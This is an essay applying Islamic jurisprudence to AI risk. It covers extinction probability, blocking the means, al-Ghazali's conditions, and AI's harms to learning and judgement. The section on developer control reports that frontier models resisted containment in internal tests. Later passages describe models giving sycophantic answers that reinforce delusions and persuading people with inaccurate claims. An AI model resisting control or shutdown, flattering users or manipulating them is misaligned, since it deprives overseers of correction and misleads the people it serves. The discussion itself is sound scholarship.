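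The history of the Quran provides a better reply. In 15:9, God promises to guard the revelation. Yet when many who knew it by heart died in the wars after the Prophet's death, the first caliph, Abu Bakr, had it collected in writing so that it would not be lost. Later the caliph Uthman sent standard copies to the provinces and ordered the others burned, because he feared that later generations would disagree about the text. According to Furber, the Prophet's companions accepted both decisions. They apparently saw no conflict between trusting God's promise and working to fulfil it. By analogy, someone who believes that God will preserve the community until the signs appear could regard AI safety research as one of the ways He does so.

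The promise also has limits. In the same hadith, the protection lasts only until Muslims kill and take captive one another, so it would not cover an AI weapon that one Muslim state used against another. Even if a small remnant survived, nearly everyone else could die. A believer can also be certain that God keeps His promises but less certain that she has understood them, since scholars disagree about how literally to read the signs and nobody knows when they will begin. The Prophet is reported to have said that if the Hour arrives while someone is holding a palm seedling, he should plant it if he can.

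Given these replies, the objection no longer excuses anyone from taking precautions, but it should still affect which ones a believer takes. Someone who accepts the hadiths has good reason to think that literal extinction before the signs is very unlikely, but no such reason to think the same of a disaster that kills half of humanity or puts everyone under the control of machines. A secular longtermist may pay a great deal for a sealed refuge where a few hundred people could survive and start again, since the distant future would depend on them. The believer would rather spend the money on preventing the disaster, and would worry mainly about the people it would kill.

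Whether many Muslims reason this way is unknown. *Muslims, the Secular, and Existential Risk*, a project led by Caroline Tee, an anthropologist of Islam at the University of Glasgow, may provide some evidence. Tee began the project at the University of Chester, with Amin El-Yousfi of Cambridge as co-leader. The University of Chester's *Research project explores Muslim responses to existential risks facing humanity* lists AI among the risks, along with pandemics, climate change and nuclear conflict. According to the University of Glasgow's *Dr Caroline Tee*, the £1.2 million grant runs from May 2024 to May 2027.

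The researchers live alongside Muslim communities in Britain and France as participant observers, while Muslim theologians advise them on the tradition. They chose the two countries because secularism works differently in each. Templeton Religion Trust's *Muslims, the Secular, and Existential Risk* describes the project as a response to a field dominated by Western, secular and scientific thinking. The team plans a book, two conferences and journal articles, but as of late November 2026, Tee's university page listed no publications from the project.

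Fieldwork of this kind could show how people use their sources when they think about catastrophe. If believers who cite the promise also prepare for floods and vaccinate their children, the objection from revelation affects their behavior less than one would expect from its logic. Fieldwork cannot show whether preserving life includes the survival of humanity, since a community may hold a view that its own sources don't support.

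## How likely a catastrophe must be before it counts

A jurist who accepts that human extinction would destroy a necessity the law protects still has to decide whether a small chance of it justifies restricting what people do. Classical jurists rarely put numbers on chances. They graded beliefs by strength, acted on the strong ones and mostly ignored the weak ones.

### Four grades of belief

Works of legal theory usually distinguish four grades of belief. Certainty (*yaqin*) leaves no room for the opposite. A person with preponderant belief (*zann*) considers one possibility more likely but accepts that the other may be true. In doubt (*shakk*), neither possibility outweighs the other. Conjecture (*wahm*) is the possibility that a person with preponderant belief considers less likely. If a forecaster sees a 5 per cent chance that an AI system will kill everyone, the disaster is conjecture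 on this scale and survival is preponderant belief.

Jurists act on preponderant belief because they would otherwise have very little to act on. A traveller who works out the direction of Mecca from the stars may pray, even though he could be slightly wrong. Jurists refuse to act on conjecture because almost anything is conceivable, and a law that gave weight to every conceivable harm would permit nothing. The Mejelle, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, gives no weight to mere supposition. For example, a man with a window above head height need not block it up just because he could use a ladder to look into the women's quarters next door.

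In that case nobody has any evidence that the man means to fetch a ladder. But a small chance can also rest on very good evidence. Suppose a host knows that one of his twenty bottles of water is poisoned, but not which. Any particular bottle has a 5 per cent chance of being the poisoned one, so it is only conjecture that it will kill, yet a jurist would hardly let him hand it to a guest. Shamsuddin (2024), in *Statistical Evaluation of Conduciveness in Sadd al-Dharāʾiʿ*, reports that the jurist al-Zarkashi (died 1392) blocked harmless things as a precaution when they were mixed up with harmful ones, which would cover the bottles. "Conjecture" can therefore mean either a guess that nothing supports or an outcome that is merely less likely than not, and the case for ignoring it is much better when it is a guess.

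Al-Ghazali thought that even a bare possibility could call for action when enough was at stake. In a theological work that Davis (2005) translates in *Al-Ghazali on Divine Essence*, al-Ghazali argues that people who hear of the prophets' miracles should look into their message before they know whether it is true. He compares them to someone who hears that a lion may have got into the house. That person would stay outside and take precautions because of the warning alone.

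Al-Ghazali was writing about the afterlife, not the law of harm, and applying his example to a technology is a further step that he did not take. The precaution in his example is also a small one. Staying out of the house until someone has checked it for the lion might take an afternoon, whereas people may die if a medicine is given up. The example is a better argument for testing a dangerous system before using it than for never building one.

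### The captives and the boat

In law, al-Ghazali required far more than a possibility of catastrophe to justify killing. *Al-Maslahah (Public Interest) With Special Reference to Al-Imam Al-Ghazali* (Laludin and Ali, 2006) describes his test case. An enemy army advances behind a screen of Muslim prisoners. The Muslim soldiers cannot shoot without killing the prisoners, who have done nothing wrong, and no text permits killing them. If the soldiers hold their fire, the enemy will defeat them and gain power over all Muslims, and the prisoners will die anyway. Al-Ghazali concludes that the soldiers may shoot. No single precedent supports him, but he thinks countless proofs together show that the law puts saving the whole community above saving a few of its members.

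He attaches three conditions. The killing must be necessary, so if the enemy is inside a fortress with its prisoners, the Muslims may not attack, because they can leave the fortress alone without losing the war. The benefit must be certain, so if the soldiers are unsure that shooting will save them, they may not shoot. The benefit must also be universal, meaning it concerns the whole community and not just a group within it.

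The last condition rules out many cases. In another of al-Ghazali's examples, a ship is slowly sinking, and the passengers believe it would stay afloat if they threw one person overboard. He forbids this because the danger threatens only some Muslims, not all of them. For the same reason, starving travellers may not kill and eat a companion. *The Rules of Killing at War* (Abou El Fadl, 1999) describes a tension in classical writing on war between looking to ultimate benefits and upholding certain principles whatever the benefit. Under al-Ghazali's conditions, benefit can override such principles, but only very rarely.

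Extinction meets the condition of universality even better than al-Ghazali's own example, since it would destroy every community at once. The condition of certainty is much harder to meet. The soldiers in his example can see the army coming, but nobody is likely to have such a clear view of an AI system that is about to kill everyone. A jurist who waited for that much certainty would probably be too late.

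Mtupah (1990), in *The Theory of al-Masalih al-Mursalah in Islamic Law*, reads al-Ghazali as requiring all three conditions for any benefit that no text supports. If that is right, a jurist could not cite such a benefit to ban a dangerous AI system without being certain of the danger. Laludin and Ali think al-Ghazali did not apply certainty and universality so strictly. They point out that he defends the penalty for drinking wine on the principle that establishing the likelihood of something is like establishing the thing itself. Drunkards tend to slander people, but some don't, so the benefit of punishing them all is neither certain nor universal. In his earlier *Shifa al-Ghalil*, he also accepts benefits that concern a single person.

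Laludin and Ali's reading also better explains the case of the captives. The soldiers want to override the ban on killing innocent people, and al-Ghazali holds them to an extraordinary standard. A government that refuses to license an AI system does not kill anyone. Patients may die without the medicines the system would have found, but al-Ghazali's boat example suggests that he would not treat this as killing, since he requires the passengers to let one another drown rather than throw anyone overboard.

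Applying the three conditions to the laboratory would be closer to his reasoning, since the laboratory is the one proposing to endanger innocent people. A new medicine would usually fail these conditions, because researchers may have safer ways to find it, they cannot be certain it will work, and it would help only people who have the disease.

A laboratory could answer that if it does not build the system, a more reckless rival will, and everyone will be in greater danger. This argument has the same structure as the argument for shooting, and the interest at stake is universal. But the laboratory would have to be certain that the rival would succeed and that building the system first would prevent the disaster, and few competitors know either of these things.

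The comparison with killing has a limit, because the conditions for shooting captives are too strict for ordinary risks. Anyone who drives a car or builds a dam puts strangers at some risk, and no jurist makes drivers meet those conditions. Al-Ghazali does not say how grave a risk must be before imposing it resembles killing.

### Blocking the means

The doctrine of blocking the means deals directly with lawful acts that may lead to harm. Its standard proof text is Quran 6:108, which forbids Muslims to insult other people's idols because those people might insult God in return. Al-Shatibi graded lawful acts by how often they lead to harm.

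| How often harm follows | Example | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly | Digging a well just behind a door that people use in the dark | Forbidden |
| Usually | Selling weapons in wartime, or grapes to a winemaker | Forbidden |
| Often, but not usually | Deferred sales that may conceal interest | Disputed |
| Rarely | Digging a well where people seldom fall in | Permitted |

He permits the acts in the last row because hardly any benefit comes without some harm, and the law therefore goes by what usually happens. For instance, courts accept testimony in murder cases even though a witness may be lying.

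Jurists nearly agree where harm is certain or highly probable, and the schools disagree mainly about the third row. In a deferred sale, for example, a man might sell a cloak for 100 dinars payable in a year and immediately buy it back for 80 in cash, which amounts to lending 80 at interest. Malik and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founders of the Maliki and Hanbali schools, forbade such sales because people so often used them to lend at interest. According to *The Tenth Source*, Malik often relied on the principle of means in his rulings, and Ahmad closely resembled him in this. Carr's *Does the Shafi'i school use Sadd al-Dharia' as a source of law?* concludes that it does not, and al-Shafi'i upheld a sale that was valid on its face. Shamsuddin adds that the Shafi'is and Hanafis still apply the spirit of the doctrine in some rulings, while the Zahiris reject it altogether. Haq's *Questioning the Validity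 of Sadd Al-Dharai' as an Islamic Legal Argument* traces the dispute to whether a strong suspicion is enough to make a lawful act unlawful.

Frequency alone would put a 5 per cent risk in the bottom row, where every school would permit it, but frequency does not explain the agreed cases very well. All the schools forbid digging a well in a public path and allow people to grow grapes. Yet most people who walk past a well don't fall in, and in any country with enough vineyards, some of the grapes are certain to become wine. If only frequency mattered, jurists should have worried more about the grapes. They must also have considered how bad the harm would be, how much good the act does, and how easily people could manage without it, for example by digging the well somewhere else.

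Several of the authorities Shamsuddin cites consider more than how likely an act is to cause harm. Al-Burhani, a modern writer on the doctrine, judges the link between an act and a harm either by how often the harm follows or by how dangerous it is. Ibn Taymiyya forbade even acts that lead to harm only occasionally, unless a greater benefit outweighed it. Ibn Ashur asked how much the community needs the act and whether the community could achieve the same end in another way.

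Muftis sometimes prohibit things without waiting for strong evidence. In 2020 the mufti of Malaysia's Federal Territory used the doctrine to prohibit FaceApp, a program that alters photographs of faces, partly out of concern that users might go on to change their gender. Anyone who accepts that ruling would find it hard to reject the case against a dangerous AI system as too speculative.

Egypt's fatwa authority has warned that scholars who overuse the doctrine of blocking the means may lead people to give up things that are permitted or even obligatory. A counterpart doctrine, opening the means, holds that whatever is needed to fulfill an obligation is itself obligatory. If the community has a duty to find cures, a laboratory could use this doctrine to argue that its work toward them is obligatory too.

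Shamsuddin found no quantitative method for judging how strongly an act leads to harm, so he proposed one. Jurists would collect data on how often the harm follows, check the data, look for correlations, and then interpret the result in light of the law. This might work well for FaceApp, but it cannot work for human extinction, which has never happened, so jurists would have to rely on forecasts.

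### A 5 per cent chance of killing everyone

Suppose a laboratory wants to build an AI system with a 5 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people and an 80 per cent chance of producing medicines that save 50 million lives. No jurist appears to have published a ruling on such a case. The numbers are invented, and each verdict in the table is constructed from rules that jurists stated for other purposes. Expected value, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability, is not a classical rule.

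| Rule | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on preponderant belief | Permit | A risk above 50 per cent |
| Blocking the means, judged by frequency | Permit | Many laboratories taking the same risk |
| Blocking the means, judged by danger | Forbid | A benefit great enough to outweigh the danger |
| Preventing harm comes first, taken literally | Forbid | No risk at all |
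| Preventing harm comes first, in close cases only | None until someone has weighed the two sides | The result of the weighing |
| Expected value | Forbid | A risk below 0.5 per cent, or medicines that save more than 500 million lives |

The strict threshold treats the deaths as conjecture and the medicines as preponderant belief, so it counts only the medicines. It would give the same answer if the risk were 49 per cent. Its answer also does not depend on the size of the harm, so it would be the same if the system threatened one person instead of everyone. The rule works tolerably well for windows and ladders, where mistakes are small and correctable.

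Judging by frequency requires deciding what to count. Al-Shatibi graded kinds of act, such as selling weapons in wartime, rather than single occasions. One laboratory with a 5 per cent risk of killing everyone falls into his lowest grade. But if fourteen laboratories each took an independent risk of 5 per cent, the chance that at least one would kill everyone would be about 51 per cent, which is enough for preponderant belief. A regulator who licensed each project because its own risk was small would have approved a set of projects that would probably end in extinction. This is a good reason to judge the kind of act, as al-Shatibi did, though nobody could ever observe the frequency, because the first failure would kill everyone.

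On expected value, the project would kill 400 million people (5 per cent of eight billion) and save 40 million (80 per cent of 50 million). That is ten deaths for every life saved, even without counting anyone who would have been born later. If the medicines would save 600 million people instead, the expected benefit would be 480 million lives, and by that measure the laboratory could go ahead. Al-Ghazali's conditions would still count against it, since many people would not need the medicines and nobody could be certain that they would work.

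AbuTaleb and colleagues do not settle the matter. They rank definite harms above speculative benefits, but this project offers a likely benefit and an uncertain harm. They also allow scholars to restrict a technology over harms that "are not immediate or certain", so it would be unfair to reverse their rule and favour the laboratory by ranking likely benefits above speculative harms. In their conclusion, they call restraint a necessity where harm is "credible and far-reaching", which a well-founded 5 per cent chance of extinction surely is. But even there they compare the harm with a speculative benefit, and they discuss no scenario in which AI kills everyone.

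Blocking the means on the basis of danger has the best claim of the rules in the table to be both Islamic and sensible. It explains why jurists forbid the well and allow the grapes, which a rule based on frequency alone can't explain, and it doesn't forbid every act that carries some risk. In practice it gives results close to those of an expected value calculation, without multiplying probability by harm. A jurist using it would also ask about alternatives, as Ibn Ashur did. If a few years of safety research could bring the risk well below 0.5 per cent, the laboratory would have another way to develop its medicines, and the jurist could tell it to wait.

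### What AI researchers and forecasters expect

The figure of 5 per cent matches the median answer to a question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which drew 2,778 AI researchers. The research group also ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The survey also asked about extinction in other ways. Depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

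The worked example uses the chance that everyone dies, which should be lower than these answers because the question also covers disempowerment. The answers date from 2023, before most of the systems that now worry people existed. A few very high estimates pull the mean above the median, so a jurist who used the mean of 16.2 per cent would expect about 1.3 billion deaths instead of the 400 million implied by the median. Under the strict threshold, both the median and the mean are conjecture.

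Individual experts' estimates vary widely around the median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives 10 to 20 per cent. Some of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "doom". The results also depend on who is asked. People who answered a similar question before a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent, presumably in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

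*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey that posed the 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers instead of to researchers. The survey is useful for finding out how models answer, but a jurist should be slow to count it as further testimony, because the models learned largely from human writing, including the writing of people who had already answered such questions.

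Islamic law lets people act on expert opinion. A patient may break the Ramadan fast because a competent physician says fasting would worsen the illness. But a physician has seen other patients with the same illness, while no AI researcher has seen AI cause an extinction. Earlier jurists doubted even physicians, because physicians were so often wrong. The survey is best treated as evidence that the danger is not just one person's imagining, without much confidence in the exact figure, which places the danger somewhere between the ladder and the poisoned bottle.

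Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that speculative scenarios distract society from the risks AI already poses, including those involving discrimination, privacy and labour rights. AbuTaleb and colleagues give preference to definite harms, which could support similar priorities. Those priorities are reasonable for a small research centre choosing how to spend its time, but a government deciding on a licence needs to consider both existing and speculative risks.

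Forecasters consider smaller disasters much more likely. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, about the chance of an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters. Both figures amount to preponderant belief, so even a jurist who ignored every risk below 50 per cent would have to take such a disaster into account, though not extinction.

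### Whether developers can control their systems

A jurist could also look at the steps leading to a catastrophe. Many of the scenarios that worry researchers begin when developers lose control of a system. AbuTaleb and colleagues seem to treat this loss of control as avoidable. In discussing liability, they assume that developers can constrain a model by design, and they blame harm mainly on companies that deploy immature or opaque systems.

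Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). It also reported that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

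The report does not show that control is impossible, and a model that resists control in a test is far from one that kills everyone. But these are two of the leading AI companies, and they have every reason to want models they can control. If they find it hard, a jurist can't assume that the right design choices exist and that developers only need to make them. In terms of the Ottoman example, the neighbours have now seen the man carrying a ladder, so their worry is no longer mere supposition, though they still don't know what he means to do with it.

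AbuTaleb and colleagues could reply that the companies did what the paper asks, since they tested the models and have not released them. That is a reasonable defence of the paper's rule on deployment, but it helps less against a system that is dangerous before anyone deploys it. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. AbuTaleb and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that restraint will last. They blame competition for weakening safety commitments, and cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop constraints it had placed on itself unilaterally.

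If a model can do harm before it leaves the laboratory, a licence that covers only its release comes too late. A jurist who wanted to block the means to that harm would have to start with training, and ask the company to show before training begins that it could contain the model and shut it down.

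## Preserving the intellect and AI's harms to knowledge and judgement

If Islamic law objects to a student having a chatbot write all her essays, the objection most likely belongs under the preservation of intellect (hifz al-aql). She is in no physical danger, so asking how likely a catastrophe is would help a jurist little. Jurists agree that preserving the intellect explains the ban on wine, but they have not settled whether this objective extends to a machine that only produces words. The answer depends first on what they mean by intellect.

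### The faculty that makes people answerable

For jurists, intellect (*aql*) is the power to understand what God and the law require. An adult who has it bears legal responsibility (*taklif*). A well-known saying of the Prophet exempts the sleeper until he wakes, the child until he grows up and the madman until he recovers his reason. Jurists do not grade people who meet this minimum by how well they think, so a farmer who cannot read must perform the same daily prayers as a professor of logic.

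The word "intellect" has wider senses outside the law. Al-Ghazali distinguishes four in *Ihya' 'Uloom al-Din*, his work on the religious life. The first is the inborn capacity for abstract thought, which separates humans from other animals and which they keep even while asleep. The second is knowledge of self-evident truths, such as that two is more than one, which even small children have. The third is what people learn from experience. The fourth is the power to foresee where an act will lead and to resist immediate pleasure. He calls the first two native and the last two acquired, and he treats the fourth as the final fruit of the other three.

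Chatbots don't remove anyone's inborn capacity to think, but one that does a student's work could keep her from learning by experience, and an app designed to hold her attention could weaken her self-control. Whether the objective of preserving the intellect covers these harms depends largely on whether it protects acquired intellect as well as native intellect.

### Why wine is the model case

The Quran banned wine in stages, and jurists made the ban their standard example of analogy. The ban's effective cause is intoxication, so they extended it to other intoxicating drinks and to drugs. Kumaş and Bölükbaş (2016), in *İslâm Ceza Hukukunda Sarhoşluk Veren İçeceklerin İçilmesi*, note that the schools of law agree about wine but differ over how much of any other intoxicating drink brings the fixed penalty.

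Jurists distinguish the effective cause of a ruling from the wisdom behind it. The wisdom behind the ban on wine is protecting the intellect, but jurists extend the ban to other drinks if they intoxicate, because intoxication is easier to observe than damage to a particular mind. Ibn Ashur quotes a saying of the Prophet that if a large amount of something intoxicates, a small amount is prohibited too.

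The analogy between wine and AI fails at its first step because a chatbot does not intoxicate. If a jurist decided that it did, the rule against even small amounts of an intoxicant would forbid asking it a single question, which nobody proposes. An argument from wine to AI therefore has to rely on the wisdom behind the ban, which gives the jurist more freedom but less certainty.

The Prophet's instruction that a judge must not rule while angry is a closer precedent. An angry judge is still sane and legally responsible, but his anger disturbs his reasoning. Jurists extended the instruction by analogy to a judge in severe hunger or pain. So the law sometimes protects the use of reason as well as the faculty itself. The precedent is limited, however, because it protects the litigants, and it requires the judge to wait without forbidding anyone to make him angry.

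### A narrow reading and a broad one

On the narrow reading, the objective covers only what disables reason. It is based on the verses and sayings about wine and the penalty for drinking it. Ibn Ashur defines the preservation of intellect broadly, as protecting people's minds from anything that disorders them, but all his examples are intoxicants: alcohol, hashish, opium, morphine, cocaine and heroin. He places Islamic learning under the preservation of religion. A jurist who followed him closely would say that a chatbot threatens religion if it teaches people to pray wrongly, but doesn't threaten any necessity if it leaves them bad at algebra.

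Writers on AI usually prefer the broad reading of preserving the intellect, which also covers learning and sound judgement. Thaib, Andriyaldi and Rosita (2025), in *The Interface of Maqashid al-Shariah with Human Cognitive Capacity and AI Innovation*, extend it to the quality and freedom of thought. They cite Quran 2:164, which invites people who reason to find signs of God in creation. Mustapha, Kamaruddin and Che Haron (2025), in *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Issues*, start from the first verses revealed to the Prophet (96:1–5), which open with a command to read. They count students' overdependence on AI as a harm to the intellect. They rank AI itself as a need rather than a necessity, because societies managed without it.

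The verses clearly show that God values reasoning and learning, but they don't show that every failure to reason well damages a necessity. For that claim, Thaib and colleagues cite a 2025 bioethics article instead of a classical jurist. The ranking of AI as a need is also doubtful, because societies once managed without hospitals, yet a hospital may be all that keeps a patient alive. Mustapha and colleagues surveyed 67 students at the University of Malaya and found that 95.5 per cent relied on AI in their studies, but this figure doesn't show whether the students lost any ability.

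Thaib and colleagues also appeal to legal responsibility, arguing that people answer for their deeds because they have an intellect. This supports the narrow reading more than their own, because the threshold for responsibility is low and a student who can no longer write an essay is just as responsible as before. Al-Ghazali's four senses of intellect are a better foundation for their reading. If the purpose of having an intellect is foresight and self-command, it would be odd for the law to protect the capacity alone. But the *Ihya* is a work of ethics and devotion, and in his legal theory al-Ghazali inferred the objective of preserving the intellect from the penalty for drinking wine.

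A middle position seems to fit the texts best. Anything that disables reason directly harms a necessity. Learning and sound judgement are ordinarily needs that surround the necessity, like the margin of al-Shatibi's protected pasture. A jurist could protect them with regulation, but not with a prohibition as strict as the one on wine. The table applies the narrow and broad readings to four harms that people often treat as one.

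| Harm from AI | What it impairs | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by false content | The inputs to reasoning | Outside the objective | Inside, if people can no longer judge soundly |
| Manipulation | The use of reason | Outside, unless it disables reason | Inside |
| Loss of skill through dependence | Acquired ability | Outside | Inside |
| Surrender of judgement | The use of reason | Outside | Inside, where the judgement is a person's own to make |

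### False content and manipulation

A man who sees a forged video of his bank's director announcing bankruptcy and rushes to withdraw his savings is reasoning well from a false premise. The forger relies on him to reason well. Islamic law has other rules against such deception, including its bans on lying, fraud and slander, and none of them requires damage to the victim's mind.

Forged religious content is more serious. Ibn Ashur thinks very few benefits concern the entire Muslim community, and he lists protecting the Sunna from forgeries as one of them. A chatbot that invented sayings of the Prophet on a large scale would therefore threaten something of the highest importance, though this harm falls under preserving religion rather than preserving the intellect.

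False content impairs the use of reason when people can no longer tell it from the truth, or when they give up trying and disbelieve true warnings as well. AI makes the two harder to tell apart. AbuTaleb and colleagues point out that models give accurate summaries and fabrications in the same confident tone, so readers lose a cue they rely on with other people. They also cite research suggesting that fluent answers make users reluctant to check them.

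Manipulation interferes with reasoning itself, for instance by exploiting fear or loneliness, and the natural precedent is the rule that a judge must not decide a case while angry. AbuTaleb and colleagues describe people who use chatbots as therapists or spiritual guides. Because developers train models partly on users' approval, the models' answers often match what such people want to hear, which can reinforce delusions. Losing touch with reality harms the intellect itself, so even a jurist who held the narrow reading would have to count this case, though it is extreme.

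The largest experiments on persuasion concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and well-chosen instructions increased persuasiveness by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

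The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information. This resembles deception more than manipulation, because the participants were responding to what looked like evidence, and some of it was wrong. Persuasion by AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A jurist would have to ask whether the claims are true and whether the method would still work on someone who understood it, because she could not object to persuasion as such.

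### Whether people learn less with AI

Researchers have much better evidence about skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial on mathematics at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, with four ninety-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and some without AI.

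Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the control group but scored 17 per cent lower on a test taken without the chatbot. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, those with the hint-giving tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems but did no better than the control group on the test. The hints removed the harm without producing a gain, and *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly emphasises this distinction.

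A newer experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half of the students were allowed to use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students who'd had access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Fourteen other experiments they reviewed also show an average gain, of 0.19 standard deviations.

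The gain depended on how students used the tool. Most asked it to explain things. A few had it write for them, and graders at first rated their essays far above the control group's. When the same students wrote without AI a week later, the advantage was gone. This is weak evidence, since only a handful of students were involved and they chose how to use AI, but it agrees with the Turkish result.

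Contractor and Reyes held study time fixed, but students at home choose how long they study. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million study records from an online mathematics platform between 2015 and 2025. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which she has to manipulate on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 26.9 per cent among college students, 31.3 per cent among high school students and only 9 per cent among middle school students. Ten-year-olds showed no detectable change.

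They then looked at placement tests taken under supervision, using 6,698 answers to questions that the platform assigned at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem had fallen by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If 60 per cent of students would previously have got a question right, about 53 per cent would now. In unsupervised tests, the odds had risen by 85 per cent. The researchers could not see who used AI, most of them work for the company that owns the platform, and the 25 per cent figure has a wide margin of error. Still, it is hard to think of anything besides AI that would improve answers only in unsupervised tests.

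Together, the studies suggest that AI can help people learn more in an hour but also tempt them to study for fewer hours. Which effect is larger depends on the design and the student. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a university physics course in which students learned more from a purpose-built AI tutor than from active-learning classes. It also cites a survey of science and engineering students, of whom 54 per cent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent used it as a shortcut to answers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found that an AI tutor in British classrooms helped students correct misconceptions as well as human tutors did, though whether the benefit lasts is not yet known.

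Results among working adults are mixed too. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which programmers who learned an unfamiliar library with AI did substantially worse on a later test without it. In another, senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later wrote better without it, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers already knew enough to learn from its drafts.

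Given this evidence, a jurist would have to rule on kinds of AI use and could not treat AI like wine. Wine makes anyone who drinks enough of it drunk, whereas the same chatbot can leave one student better informed and another worse informed. A school could let students use AI to explain a method but forbid them to use it to do the exercises in courses meant to give them practice.

Ibn Ashur calls a benefit illusory if it looks like a benefit but turns out on investigation to be a harm. His example is narcotics, which users enjoy without gaining anything real. The unsupervised test scores fit this category very well, because marks rise at home but fall in the examination hall.

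One objection to these concerns is that people had similar worries about calculators and search engines. *Maqasid Syariah dan Krisis Akal di Balik Kecanggihan AI*, a reader's blog post on Indonesia's Retizen, replies convincingly that a calculator only calculates and a search engine only searches, but a chatbot composes the argument. That difference matters for essays. Even so, losing a skill matters only if people still need it, and few adults still need long division. They do need to be able to turn a described situation into an equation, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the machine has answered the right question.

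These studies show learners failing to gain an ability, not adults losing one they already had. In al-Ghazali's terms, this is a harm to acquired intellect, which only the broad reading covers.

### Handing judgement to a machine

People can keep their skills and still stop using them. An experienced judge might sign whatever sentence a system recommends without opening the file. A woman who is able to decide whether to forgive her brother might ask a chatbot and follow its advice.

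Thaib and colleagues argue that surrendering moral decisions to technology risks undermining legal responsibility. But the woman remains legally responsible because she is a sane adult, and she answers for following bad advice as she would for any other choice. Many classical jurists held a man to a divorce he pronounced while drunk, if he had got drunk by choice, so they would be very unlikely to have excused someone for consulting an app. She might, however, lose practice in making decisions for which she will remain responsible.

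The tradition also does not condemn relying on others. Laypeople follow qualified scholars on law, and patients follow physicians. When discussing how people understand scripture, al-Ghazali is scathing about those who accept things on authority when they could use their own insight. He compares such a person to a blind man who stumbles over the pots in a house and complains that nobody has put them away. But he does not suggest that every believer should become a jurist.

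Surrendering judgement to a machine is clearly wrong where the law gives that judgement to a particular person. A judge has to decide the case himself, and a witness has to report what she herself saw. The duties of these roles already forbid surrender, whatever the objective of preserving intellect covers. Private decisions are harder to assess. A jurist who objected to the woman's habit would need the broad reading of that objective, and would also have to explain why asking a machine is worse than asking an aunt. One possible reason is that millions of people may be asking the same machine.

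### Suspicion modelled on hadith criticism

AbuTaleb and colleagues propose a general defence they call disciplined suspicion, modelled on the early history of hadith. In the first Muslim centuries, people forged many sayings of the Prophet, and the Iraqi city of Kufa was notorious for it. Scholars responded by demanding the chain of transmitters for each report. They investigated whether each transmitter was honest, had a good memory and could have met the person he claimed to quote.

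AbuTaleb and colleagues want Muslims to approach AI in the same spirit. They reject "calibrated trust", meaning assuming that a source is reliable and adjusting when it makes mistakes. They argue that users should start from doubt and that whoever uses an output should bear the burden of proof. They cite the Quran's demand that people produce their proof (2:111) and its command to verify news (49:6).

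The best part of the proposal is that it places the burden of proof on the person who repeats a claim. A preacher who uses a chatbot's hadith in his sermon cannot blame the chatbot if the hadith is false, and his congregation does not have to disprove it. The rule also matches an old saying that repeating everything one hears is enough to make a person a liar.

However, the contrast with calibrated trust does not fit the history very well, because hadith critics started from doubt and then calibrated their trust to each transmitter's record. They compared his reports with those of other students of the same teacher, and if he proved accurate, they graded him as trustworthy and accepted later reports from him. Verse 49:6 orders people to verify news that a *wrongdoer* brings, and many jurists inferred that people may accept an upright person's report without verifying it. AbuTaleb and colleagues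 come close to the critics' method when they later recommend "calibrated skepticism".

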